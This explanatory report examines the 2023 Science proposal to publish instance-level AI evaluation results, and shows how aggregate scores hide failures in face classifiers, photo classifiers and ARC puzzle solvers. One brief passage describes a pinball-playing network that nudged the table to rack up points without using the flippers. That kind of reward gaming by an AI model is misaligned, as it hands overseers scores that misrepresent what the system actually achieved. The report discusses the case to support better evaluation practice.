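# Instance-level reporting of AI evaluation results: the 2023 proposal by Burnell and colleagues and what came of it

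## How an evaluation turns many answers into one score

Instance-level reporting means publishing how an AI system did on every question of a test, along with its overall score. Developers, researchers and governments test AI systems to judge what the systems can do and where people can safely rely on them, and they usually report the outcome as one number, such as "90% accuracy". In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023), Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues asked the field to publish the answers behind that number too. Every evaluation already produces these answers to calculate its final score.

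### From a thousand answers to one number

In a hypothetical test, a company wants to know how well a system reads the total from a photographed receipt, so its evaluators collect 1,000 photographs and write down the correct total for each. Each photograph with its correct total is an *instance*, or single test case (also called an "item", "sample" or "example"). If the evaluators fix the photographs and the scoring rule so that other teams can compare their systems on the same test, the test is a *benchmark*.

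Next, software usually sends each instance to the system and stores the answers. The decisions evaluators make beforehand include which instances to use, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the outputs, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. Evaluators often run each instance several times because a language model may answer the same question differently the second time.

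Then the evaluators score each answer. In the receipt test, the right total earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Other tests give partial credit, measure how long the system took, or have a second AI model grade the answer. Scoring already loses some information, because a system that reads £41.20 as £41.26 gets the same 0 as one that reads it as £4,120. A system that crashes also gets a 0 once the scores are averaged. *Benchy* (2026), a proposed common language for describing benchmarks, records a wrong answer as a zero and a failed run as a blank, but counts both as zero in the benchmark score. A reader who sees only that score cannot tell a system that misreads receipts from one whose connection keeps dropping.

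The evaluators now have a table of 1,000 rows, each with the system's output on one instance and the score for that output. These are the *instance-level results*. Averaging the scores gives the *aggregate score*, here the percentage of totals that the system read correctly. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) observes that every benchmark run produces the full table, and that teams routinely discard it once they have the average.

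Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, writes the same procedure as a formula. Call the system π, one instance μ, and the system's average score over repeated attempts at that instance ψ(π, μ). With N instances, the benchmark score is

(1/N) × [ψ(π, μ₁) + ψ(π, μ₂) + … + ψ(π, μ_N)]

The average score estimates how the system would do over all the cases the task could present, with each case weighted by how often it occurs. The weighting matters because the average describes performance on the particular mix of cases in the test, and the people who assembled the test determined that mix, whether or not they thought about it.

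### Why nobody can work back from the average

Some receipts are harder to read than others. Any property of an instance that may affect performance is a *feature*: for a receipt, perhaps the language, the lighting, or whether a till printed it or a person wrote it by hand. A *breakdown* reports the score separately for each group of instances that share a feature. If every instance belongs to exactly one group, the overall accuracy is a weighted sum:

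overall accuracy = sum over groups of (share of instances in the group × accuracy in the group)

Suppose that 900 of the receipts are printed (kind A) and 100 are handwritten (kind B), and that two systems take the test.

| | Kind A (900) | Kind B (100) | Score on the test | Score if half the cases are kind B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 891 right (99%) | 9 right (9%) | 90% | 54% |
| System Y | 810 right (90%) | 90 right (90%) | 90% | 90% |

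For X the sum is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 9 = 90. For Y it is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 90 = 90, so the two systems tie on a leaderboard. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, with 90 cases from one group of people and 10 from another. A system that is right about everyone in the first group and wrong about everyone in the second also scores 90%.

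If a business buys both systems and half of its receipts are handwritten, X gets 54% of the totals right and Y still gets 90%. X is the better choice only where fewer than one receipt in ten is handwritten. The two systems tied on the test because exactly one in ten of its receipts happened to be handwritten.

Could a careful reader have spotted the difference from the score? No, not even one who knew how many receipts of each kind the test contained. That reader has one equation with two unknowns:

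0.9 × (accuracy on kind A) + 0.1 × (accuracy on kind B) = 90%

Every way of getting 900 receipts right satisfies the equation. The system may have read all 900 printed receipts correctly and no handwritten ones, or 899 and 1, and so on down to 800 printed and all 100 handwritten, which makes 101 combinations. So accuracy on printed receipts must be between 88.9% and 100%, but accuracy on handwritten receipts could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A reader can learn a fair amount from an overall score about the biggest group in a test, but almost nothing about a small one. With more groups, the accuracy on each is even harder to determine, because each group adds an unknown and the reader still has only one equation.

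Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, use simple algebra to work out how much a system's average error changes when the mix of groups changes. The same algebra applies to a score. With two groups, the change in the score equals the change in one group's share times the gap between the groups. X's gap is 90 points, so when the share of handwritten receipts rises from 0.1 to 0.5, X loses 0.4 × 90 = 36 points. Y has no gap, so changing the mix of printed and handwritten receipts cannot change its score. With more than two groups, the change is at most the gap between the best and worst groups times the total share that shifts.

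There is also reason to expect the weak group to be small. In a simulation, Kim and colleagues gave TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, training examples drawn 90% from two large groups and 10% from two small ones. They then tested it on equal numbers from all four groups. Accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups and was about 31% in the worst one. A system that learns mostly from common cases can end up poor at rare ones, and those failures will barely lower its score on a test with the same lopsided mix as the training data.

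Researchers who study such shifts use other summary numbers. *Change is Hard* (2023) defines worst-group accuracy, the score on the group the system handles worst, and adjusted accuracy, the average on a test with equal numbers of examples from every group. X would get 9% on the first and 54% on the second, and Y would get 90% on both, so either number would have been enough to tell the two systems apart. But to calculate either one, somebody first has to suspect that handwriting matters and then mark each receipt as printed or handwritten, a job known as *annotation*.

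### What the average is good for

The average is still useful. Burden, who thinks the field is fixated on benchmark scores, grants that benchmarks are useful for tracking progress over time and comparing models. An average also lets a buyer compare forty systems without reading 40,000 answers.

Averaging also reduces noise. Any one answer is partly luck: the evaluators happened to pick this receipt and not a slightly clearer one, and a language model's output has some randomness of its own. Over many instances the luck tends to cancel out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error is then the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool. If answers are simply right or wrong, it is

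√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy as a fraction and n the number of instances. At 90% accuracy this comes to about 0.95 percentage points with 1,000 instances and 3 points with 100. So a breakdown has a price: Y's figure for handwritten receipts is about three times as noisy as its figure for the whole test. For telling X from Y this hardly matters, as nobody will mistake 9% for 90%. But if the evaluators cut the test into groups of ten receipts, the standard error at 90% accuracy would be 9.5 points, and plenty of the gaps they found would be chance.

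A ranking makes even the full average look more exact than it is. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, re-analyses one public ranking of several models. A third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

Instance-level results also make comparisons between models more precise. When two models answer the same questions, they tend to do badly on the same ones, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes that shared variation. In an invented comparison on 5,000 mathematics problems, Miller gives each model's score a standard error of 0.7 points. Someone with only the two scores and their standard errors would calculate a standard error of about 1 point for the difference. Working question by question reduces it to 0.7, so a smaller gap between the models can be distinguished from chance.

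### A breakdown or the full results

An evaluator who wants to give readers more than a single score can publish a breakdown or the whole table of instance-level results. A breakdown is shorter and easier to read, but its author chooses which feature to break the results down by. Separate scores for printed and handwritten receipts show whether handwriting is a problem, but not whether X also fails on receipts in Polish or on faded paper. Like the single score, each figure in a breakdown is an average, so readers cannot recover the individual results from it.

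Barocas and colleagues describe the many such choices that go into a disaggregated evaluation, their term for one that breaks results down by groups of people. Its designers decide what the evaluation is for, which groups to report, whether to test the whole system or one component, and whether to test in a laboratory or where people will use the system. Some of these choices change the results.

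With the full results and the photographs, the reader can pick out the Polish receipts and count. Burnell and colleagues point out that this works even if the evaluators annotated nothing, because other researchers can extract features themselves if they can get the test data. Without the receipts, a column of 1,000 ones and zeros is little more useful than the average. Re-sorting also cannot recover cases that the evaluators left out. Barocas and colleagues mention tests of face-identification systems that use only images in which other software has already detected a face. Such a test cannot show who goes unrecognised because the software never found their face.

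A breakdown of scores by task can miss differences that show up in the results for individual questions. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work on statistical models for evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. One consists of word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on both, but their results for individual questions over repeated attempts were quite different. On the table problems, results were more consistent across attempts at the same question and varied more between questions. On the logic problems, they were less consistent across attempts and varied less between questions. This difference is useful to someone deciding whether to ask a model the same question twice.

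NIST also used the answers of 22 models to estimate how hard each question was in GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The question writers had labelled the questions by difficulty, which is the obvious feature to use in a breakdown, but these labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. If an evaluator had published only the scores by labelled difficulty, readers could not have discovered this difference between subjects.

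## The 2023 article: its argument and four guidelines

Burnell and colleagues made this request in a three-page article that contains no new experiment. *Science* published it on 14 April 2023 as a Policy Forum, the journal's format for commentary on policy. Ryan Burnell, the first author, was a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and his fifteen co-authors included psychologists and computer scientists. Most of them held posts at universities, including Cambridge, Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Leeds and the Universitat Politècnica de València. Ellen Voorhees had retired from NIST. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein worked at Google, and Murray Shanahan and Joel Leibo worked at DeepMind, an AI laboratory under the same parent company, so they were asking for disclosure that their own employers would have to make.

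### Two complaints

By 2023 developers were bringing AI systems into driving and medical diagnosis, where a failure can be devastating. Burnell and colleagues see two obstacles to deciding where a given system is safe to use. Aggregate scores make it hard to predict how the system will behave in a particular situation, and researchers rarely release the instance-level results that others would need to examine its performance in more detail.

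They illustrate the first obstacle mainly with a face classifier that was right 90% of the time overall but wrong about a third of the time on darker-skinned women. They note that its accuracy also depends on the mix of cases, and would be much higher if it were tested only on light-skinned faces.

A second example concerns averages over whole tasks. The Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, or BIG-bench, contains more than 200 tasks for language models, and its leaderboard combines the results into one overall score. A plain average gives every task the same weight, so understanding sports counts as much as causal reasoning. A model that gains 30 points on sports and loses 30 on causal reasoning keeps the same overall score. With 200 tasks, each accounts for half a percent of the total, so a model that gets every causal reasoning question wrong loses at most half a point.

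Weighting tasks equally also gives their questions unequal weight when tasks differ in size. If one task has 50 questions and another has 5,000, each question in the smaller task counts a hundred times as much. Every average uses some set of weights, but Burnell and colleagues object that researchers seldom think about the weights or explain them.

The receipt reader in the previous section could sensibly be scored by weighting each kind of receipt by how often the business sees it. Nobody knows the corresponding mix of tasks for a language model that people use for almost anything, which is why Burnell and colleagues think the problem grows as systems become more general. Burnell told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that adding up such different abilities means combining "apples and oranges".

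The second obstacle affects anyone with a question that the original evaluators didn't address. A researcher may want to check a system for bias against a minority, track down a bug, or judge whether the system is safe in a particular setting. In robotics, it helps to see the sequence of actions a robot took as well as whether it succeeded. Without instance-level results, the researcher has to pay to run the evaluation again or accept the published score without checking it. In a July 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Burnell added that many companies were limiting access to their most advanced models. Without access, a researcher may be unable to rerun the evaluation even with the money to do so.

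### Where the 4% figure comes from

To support their second complaint, Burnell and colleagues say that only 4% of papers in top AI venues fully report their evaluation results. They cite *State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018), a survey with the broader purpose of finding out whether AI researchers document their work well enough for others to reproduce it. The survey examined 400 papers, 100 from each of four conferences, the 2013 and 2016 meetings of the International Joint Conference on AI (IJCAI) and the 2014 and 2016 meetings of the Association for the Advancement of AI (AAAI). Of these papers, 325 were empirical.

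They checked each empirical paper for sixteen items, such as whether it shared its test data or named its hardware. One item read "Results: Are the results shared?" By results they meant the experiment's actual output, "such as the classes or decisions made". For an image classifier, that would be its label for each picture, which is close to what this report calls instance-level results.

The percentage for this item appears only in a chart, and the text states only that few papers provide their results. Gundersen and three co-authors later reported that 12 of the 325 papers, or 3.7%, passed (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, 2026). The article's figure is therefore correct.

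The article describes the figure less precisely. Burnell and colleagues call the survey recent, but the papers in it were seven to ten years old by April 2023. The "top AI venues" were two conference series and did not include NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three other leading venues for machine learning. The article also adds the word "fully", although the survey recorded only yes or no. Sampling error matters less than these problems, since the standard error on 12 out of 325 is about one percentage point by the formula in the previous section.

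The true share of papers with instance-level results may have been lower than 4%. Coakley and colleagues wrote instructions for a language model to repeat the survey's checks on 56,800 papers. Under these instructions, a paper counts as sharing its results if it links to result files or charts, or if it puts results in an appendix, even if those results are only more averages. If the people who read the 325 papers were equally lenient, some of the 12 may have contained no instance-level results.

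Coakley and colleagues then dropped the item because 12 positive cases were too few to check the language model against, so their study gives no newer figure. Their trial run shows how an average can hide a failure. The model agreed with the human readers on this item 96.7% of the time, but a program answering "no" for every empirical paper would have agreed 96.3% of the time. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of true cases that it finds with the share of its finds that are true, was 30.8%.

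Trend data do exist for other kinds of sharing. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical papers at five large conferences that released their code rose from 13% to 69%, so disclosure habits in the field can change within a decade. But a reader who has only the code must still pay to run it to get the results.

### The four guidelines

Burnell and colleagues put their recommendations in a box addressed to researchers and organisations.

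Under Guideline 1, which covers the write-up, evaluators should break performance down wherever possible by features hypothesised or shown to affect it. They should also explain how they aggregated results, such as why every task has equal weight or why a crash counts as a wrong answer. Finally, they should describe the analyses they ran to explore the system's performance. A reader who sees one striking gap needs to know whether the evaluators looked at two features or two hundred.

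Under guideline 2, benchmark builders should design each benchmark to test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically, and annotate each instance with its features. They usually collect a large dataset and set aside a random part of it as the test, so the test has roughly the same mix of features as the dataset. If a tenth of all receipts are handwritten, a twentieth are in Polish and a tenth are badly lit, and these properties are unrelated, then one receipt in 2,000 has all three, and a random test of 1,000 receipts more likely than not contains none.

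A systematic design would instead fill all eight combinations (handwritten or printed, Polish or not, badly lit or not) with 125 receipts each. At 90% accuracy, the standard error within one combination would be about 2.7 points, small enough to reveal any large weakness. However, the overall average would describe a mix of receipts that no business has, so anyone who wants a forecast must reweight the groups to match their own mix. To obtain the rare cases, Burnell and colleagues suggest using a program to generate instances with the required features, or having people and programs search for instances that a system gets wrong.

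Guideline 3 asks evaluators to release every result they recorded, for each system on each instance. The examples in the box are success or failure, response time, a partial or full trace, and cumulative reward (the running total of points a system earns while learning by trial and error). Evaluators can put these data in a paper's supplementary materials or in a public repository. Some researchers test a system several times, either holding out a different part of the data each time (cross-validation) or trying different training settings (hyperparameter optimisation). Ideally, they should report each run and each split separately so that readers can see how much the results vary. The guideline does not oblige evaluators to record anything, so a team that stores only success or failure could comply by publishing just that.

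Guideline 4 is that evaluators should publish information about each test instance, including its correct label and all its annotated features, because the results alone are of little use to outsiders.

The article does not mention that following Guideline 4 can make a benchmark less useful for testing later general language models. Developers train these models on text from the internet, so a test published with its answers can end up in the next model's training data and inflate its score, a problem known as contamination. The risk was small for a fixed set of photographs in 2018. In his July 2023 summary, Burnell names contamination as one reason benchmarks were becoming obsolete so quickly, but he does not connect it with the request to publish test instances and their labels.

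### Why researchers publish so little, and who could change it

Burnell and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the data. Modern systems need so much of it that nobody curates it closely, and a test set split off at random from that data also lacks annotations. An evaluator who wants to break down results by lighting, for example, can't do so because nobody recorded the lighting.

The remaining reasons concern incentives. Leaderboards and competitions offer prestige, and sometimes money, for beating the best existing score, so researchers have reason to improve one number and publish fast. Leading conferences have strict page limits and quick turnarounds. Most AI papers present a new algorithm and include results to show that it works. Burnell and colleagues think this is why AI has paid less attention to experimental design than psychology or physics has. Cleaning, documenting and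 maintaining a file of results is extra work that brings little credit. Sharing the file is also risky for researchers, since other people may find flaws in the system or use the data to publish first.

The article's remedies are spread over several paragraphs. Arranged by who would have to act, they look like this:

| Who would act | What Burnell and colleagues propose | Obstacle it addresses |
|---|---|---|
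| Reviewers and editors | Ask for breakdowns when a paper has none | Papers that centre on the algorithm |
| Conferences and journals | Change page limits and add instance-level results to reporting guidelines | Lack of space, lack of any expectation |
| Funding agencies | Make the release of results a condition of funding | Unrewarded work |
| Publishers of results | Possibly give each set of results an identifier that others can cite | Lack of credit |
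| Companies | Set rules for breakdowns and aggregation, and share results alongside preprints and press releases | Development outside universities |
| Policy-makers | Write breakdowns into safety standards | Development outside universities |

In discussing companies, Burnell and colleagues welcome the growing support for model cards, documents that describe how a system works and justify the way its developers evaluated it. Their example for policy-makers is MINIMAR (Minimum Information for Medical AI Reporting), a proposed standard for what reports on medical AI should contain. They suggest amending it to require that reports explain their aggregation decisions and break down results by relevant features.

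The article offers no real remedy for two of the obstacles. Burnell and colleagues write only that the field "needs to reckon with" the possible harm of leaderboards. A citable identifier rewards researchers whose data prove useful to others, but it gives no incentive to those who fear their data will expose a flaw. Only a requirement would get those researchers to share, and the one firm requirement in the list, a condition of funding, does not apply to companies that pay for their own research.

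Coakley and colleagues compared the yearly growth of seven documentation practices before and after the five conferences introduced reproducibility checklists or, in ICLR's case, an optional statement. Growth was faster afterwards in 15 of 35 cases, about what chance would produce. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with open code rose by 5.0 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 4.9 a year after it.

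This is discouraging, but it is weak evidence against the proposal. The researchers could not control for authors choosing conferences based on the conferences' rules, and sharing instance-level results was not among the seven practices. One of the seven also improved. The share of NeurIPS papers naming the hardware they used had been rising by 0.8 points a year, and after the checklist it rose by 11.7. Perhaps a checklist works best for things that are easy to supply and that hardly anyone had thought to mention. Hardly anyone had thought to share instance-level results either, but they are harder to supply than hardware details.

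### What the authors concede

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that annotating every instance takes a lot of labour and that detailed reports take up space. Deciding which features matter also takes time and expertise, and sometimes requires research of its own. These demands have to be weighed against what would happen if the system failed, and they say that no single solution fits every case. They also accept that privacy or practical constraints sometimes prevent release, though they think release should be possible in most cases.

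Burnell and colleagues also warn that splitting the data into small groups can produce patterns that are not real. Suppose evaluators test 20 features that make no difference, and count a gap as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Burnell and colleagues recommend using many diverse instances, correcting for the number of comparisons, and choosing the important features beforehand where possible.

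Their claim that these measures avoid the problem is too strong. With 20 features, the simplest correction lowers the significance threshold for each from 5% to 0.25%. That brings the chance of any false alarm back under 5%, but it also makes real gaps in small groups harder to detect, and those are the gaps an average is most likely to hide.

Because it is hard to know which features matter, Burnell and colleagues also suggest using a regression or a deep-learning model to find the ones that predict success. This can reveal features nobody had thought of, but it is the opposite of choosing them beforehand. An evaluator should confirm any feature found this way on instances not used in the search.

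### How much of the argument has evidence behind it

One good example is enough to show that an overall score can hide a serious failure, and Burnell and colleagues cite several besides the face classifier: an image classifier that relied on backgrounds and watermarks, systems that could handle "top" and "bottom" but struggled with "boundary", and a breast-screening system that missed cancers which all six radiologists in a comparison had caught. These examples don't show how often a breakdown of the results would change someone's decision. Burnell and colleagues chose them because the detail was revealing, and they cite no survey of evaluations in which researchers broke down the average score and found nothing of interest.

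Burnell and colleagues base their claim that results are seldom available on the survey of papers from 2013 to 2016. They add that platforms for sharing code and data, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, rarely hold instance-level results, and that recreating results is getting more expensive. Both claims are plausible, but Burnell and colleagues give no count of the instance-level results on these platforms and no prices for recreating results.

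Burnell and colleagues' account of the causes is mostly their own judgement as people who know the field. They cite a 2021 paper on reproducibility by Joelle Pineau and co-authors for the influence of leaderboards and the fear of being scooped, but they cite nothing for the effect of page limits. They also point out that researchers can put detailed results in supplementary materials or online, where space is no problem. So page limits may explain why a paper has no table of breakdowns, but they can hardly explain why the detailed results weren't shared elsewhere.

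The article's most doubtful claim is that more detailed reporting would be "a win-win situation for developers and the wider community" in most areas of AI. Outsiders would clearly benefit. Developers would benefit from finding their own systems' weak points, but they can do that privately. For them, publishing mainly adds exposure, which Burnell and colleagues list among the reasons for not publishing. Breakdowns may well be win-win, but the case for publishing instance-level results depends on benefits to other people, and developers will probably need some pressure to do it.

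Burnell and colleagues cite HELM, a language-model benchmark whose developers published instance-level results for a variety of models, as proof that release is feasible. They also argue that if psychology and medicine can make progress despite harder privacy problems, AI should also be able to. HELM shows that a willing team can release such results, but the comparison with other sciences is weaker evidence because the article does not say how much data those fields share or which of their rules helped.

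### Reception in 2023

The article came out a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, and reporters asked about that model. OpenAI had advertised that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers, but had not detailed which questions it got wrong. Burnell told VentureBeat that the model might still be useful in legal work, but that "just knowing that it scores 90th percentile on the bar exam is insufficient" for deciding whether to use it. If the questions it failed were important or of a common kind, a law firm might not want to rely on it. A percentile gives even less information about individual answers than a percentage, since it only ranks the total score against those of human candidates.

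He was more pessimistic in that interview than in the article. He thought conferences and journals were moving in the right direction, and he praised Hugging Face and Meta for trying to follow good practice. But companies such as OpenAI were turning from research to product development and keeping secret how they built their models. He did not dispute that this protected their competitive edge, but he worried that the same culture would encourage them to report flattering results and keep quiet about failures. He wanted independent groups to have access to the systems and thought regulation was probably part of the answer.

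VentureBeat reported that, according to the article, benchmarks may miss how systems deal with ambiguity or interact with people. Those are reasonable criticisms of benchmarks, but they do not appear in the article, and publishing every answer to a test would not fix them. The University of Leeds' *More transparency needed about merits of AI* was closer to the article. It quoted Anthony Cohn, a co-author, who warned that without more openness people "could end up trusting a system when they shouldn't", and the university gave the example of a credit-card system that is accurate overall but biased against a minority of applicants.

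Melanie Mitchell, another co-author and a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, addressed the weakest point of the proposals in a news item from the institute. She acknowledged that changing how researchers publish is not enough, because so much AI development happens in industry. She mentioned the discussion about regulatory approval modeled on that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires certain tests before a medical product can be sold in the United States, and said this was perhaps the next step for machine learning products.

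Later data on conference papers fit her point. Coakley and colleagues found that since 2018, papers with at least one industry author have tended to document their methods better than purely academic ones. Over roughly the same period, the share of papers with an industry author fell from its peak. Companies follow publication norms when they publish, but those norms don't apply to systems they release without a paper.

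## Faces, photographs and mammograms: failures that overall scores hid

Burnell and colleagues took their main examples of failures hidden by overall scores from four earlier studies, which tested face classifiers, photograph classifiers, puzzle-solving programs, and a system that reads mammograms. The evidence is uneven, since the error rates for faces come from groups of several hundred people, while the comparison between "boundary" and "top" or "bottom" is based on one program that solved four puzzles of one kind and one of the other.

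### Guessing a person's sex from a photograph

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that label a photographed face as male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese computer-vision company. The tests took place in April and May 2017.

Existing collections of faces contained few darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 people, they made up 4.4%, or 22 people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The researchers merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker" because a rating based on a photograph can easily be off by one point. Of the four groups by skin type and gender, darker-skinned women were the smallest,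 with about 270 members.

| Product | Error, everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

So the classifier in the *Science* article, with 90% accuracy overall and error rates of 34.5% and 0.8%, is the one from Face++. Burnell's July 2023 summary replaces 34.5% with 34.7%, which is IBM's error rate. He probably took it from the abstract of *Gender Shades*, which gives the highest error rate among the three products. The difference is at most one woman in a group of about 270, but IBM's overall accuracy was 87.9%, so 34.7% and 90% describe different products.

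The Face++ results also show that breaking results down by one feature at a time may not be enough. The error rate was 21.3% for women and 0.7% for men, and 16.5% for darker faces and 4.7% for lighter ones. Either breakdown would have revealed a problem, but both figures are far below the 34.5% error rate for darker-skinned women, because each breakdown averages them with people whom the product classified much better. A reader who saw only the breakdown by skin type would also have wrongly expected Face++ to do badly on darker-skinned men.

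One number in the Face++ row is probably a mistake. The four error rates, weighted by the size of each group, average 9.2%, but the table gives an overall rate of 10.0%. The same calculation matches the overall rates for Microsoft and IBM. If the error rate for lighter-skinned women were between 9% and 10%, rather than the printed 6.0%, the row would roughly agree with the printed totals for everyone, for all women and for all lighter-skinned people. This doesn't affect the two figures that Burnell and colleagues quote. Anyone with the 1,270 individual results could check the rate by counting the errors, but a reader of the printed table can only infer the mistake.

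Buolamwini and Gebru calculated the overall score and the breakdown from the same faces, although Burnell and colleagues write as if a reassuring score came first and a "subsequent breakdown" showed it was misleading. None of the companies' documentation gave the product's accuracy on an existing benchmark for this task. If Face++ had published a score from a typical benchmark, it might have looked even better. The same error rates would give an accuracy of 96% or 97% with the mix of people in IJB-A, where 59% are lighter-skinned men.

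Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether the photographs themselves could explain the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and the sitters' poses varied less. They looked only at the 437 South African members, whose portraits were of good quality and who had the widest range of skin types. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of the darker-skinned women in this group and none of the lighter-skinned people. The researchers don't blame skin colour alone, since it may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data. The breakdown shows which people the products fail on, but finding out why would take another experiment.

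Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test on the versions available in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). At the three companies named in the first study, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The contrast suggests that naming the companies pushed them to act, though there was no control group, and the three companies could have downloaded the portraits and tuned their products on them.

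### The text in the corner of the horse photographs

A system can also get the right answer for a reason that will not hold outside the test. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them.

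Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a modern case in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories such as "horse", "car" and "aeroplane". They compared a deep neural network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both classifiers did very well on the test photographs.

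They used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation to see what each classifier was responding to. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 10 for "horse". The method works backwards, dividing the 10 among the classifier's last components according to how much each contributed, then dividing each share among the components that fed into it, and so on until every pixel has a share. The pixels' shares still add up to 10. Colouring each pixel by its share produces a heatmap of the photograph.

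The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was strongest in the lower left corner, where a line of text named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and it was distinctive of horses in this collection. Nobody had noticed, because people rarely look through thousands of photographs one by one.

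A heatmap only suggests what a classifier relies on, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the images to check. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's confidence in the label "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

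The test score could not reveal any of this because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags. Burnell and colleagues use the case to argue that instance-level analysis is essential. They are right in that somebody had to look at individual images, but a published file of right and wrong answers would not have been enough. A reader with the file and the photographs could compare accuracy on tagged and untagged horses, but only after suspecting the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues needed the classifier itself to make the heatmaps.

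Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so they also developed SpRAy, a method that groups similar heatmaps for a person to inspect. It found four groups for the Fisher vector classifier's horse photographs. The classifier responded to the horse and rider in one group, to hurdles and other surroundings of the sport in another, and to tags in the remaining two, one with upright photographs and the other with wide ones. It had therefore learned several ways to identify horses, some of which would fail elsewhere, and Burnell and colleagues go too far when they write that it had not really learned to identify them.

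SpRAy also found a flaw in the neural network, which had seemed to be the sound one of the two models. The network accepts only square images, so the software fills in the borders of images that aren't square. The filling around a photograph of an aeroplane is usually plain blue, and the network had come to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they checked heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand.

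They found something similar in a neural network that played a pinball video game better than people do. It nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled endlessly back and forth over a scoring switch, without using the flippers. A real table would register a tilt and end the game. The total score was excellent, but people had to watch the games to see how the network had achieved it.

### Tops, bottoms and boundaries

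The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid.

Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, tested whether a program that solves one task about a concept can solve others about the same concept. They took the program that had come second in a 2020 ARC competition and picked two tasks it had solved, one involving top and bottom and the other involving a boundary. Then they wrote new tasks around each concept, such as picking out the topmost object or moving every object to the nearest edge. The program solved 29% of the top-and-bottom tasks and 8% of the boundary tasks.

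Those percentages are 4 tasks out of 14 and 1 out of 12. If five successes fell at random among 26 tasks, the 12 boundary tasks would get one or none of them about 21% of the time. Odouard and Mitchell say they give the figures only to illustrate their method, because there were so few tasks. The *Science* article, which Mitchell co-wrote, leaves out this caution. Burnell and colleagues write that "systems" did much worse on boundary problems, and that this suggests the concept is harder for systems to learn. But there was only one system, and it hadn't learned any concepts. It searched through combinations of 50 hand-coded grid operations, so a low score might just mean that few of those operations suited boundaries.

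The same study has better evidence for the general point. Odouard and Mitchell also tested two neural networks on RAVEN, a set of picture puzzles modelled on an IQ test. One network solved 89% of 10,000 standard test puzzles. On new puzzles designed around single concepts, it solved 62% of 210 about sameness and 68% of 80 about progression, such as shapes that grow along a row. The other network solved 73% of the standard puzzles, 49% of the sameness puzzles and 44% of the progression puzzles. These drops are far too large to be due to chance, and they support the *Science* article's recommendation to vary features deliberately when building a test.

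A larger test of the ARC concepts followed within weeks of the *Science* article. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) wrote ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, with three test grids per task. Two of the concepts concerned boundaries and two concerned top and bottom. Each solver had three guesses per grid.

| Solver | Extend to boundary | Move to boundary | Top and bottom, 2D | Top and bottom, 3D |
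|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-place program | 47% | 30% | 57% | 3% |
| First-place program | 77% | 37% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 20% | 23% | 20% |
| People | 93% | 91% | 95% | 93% |

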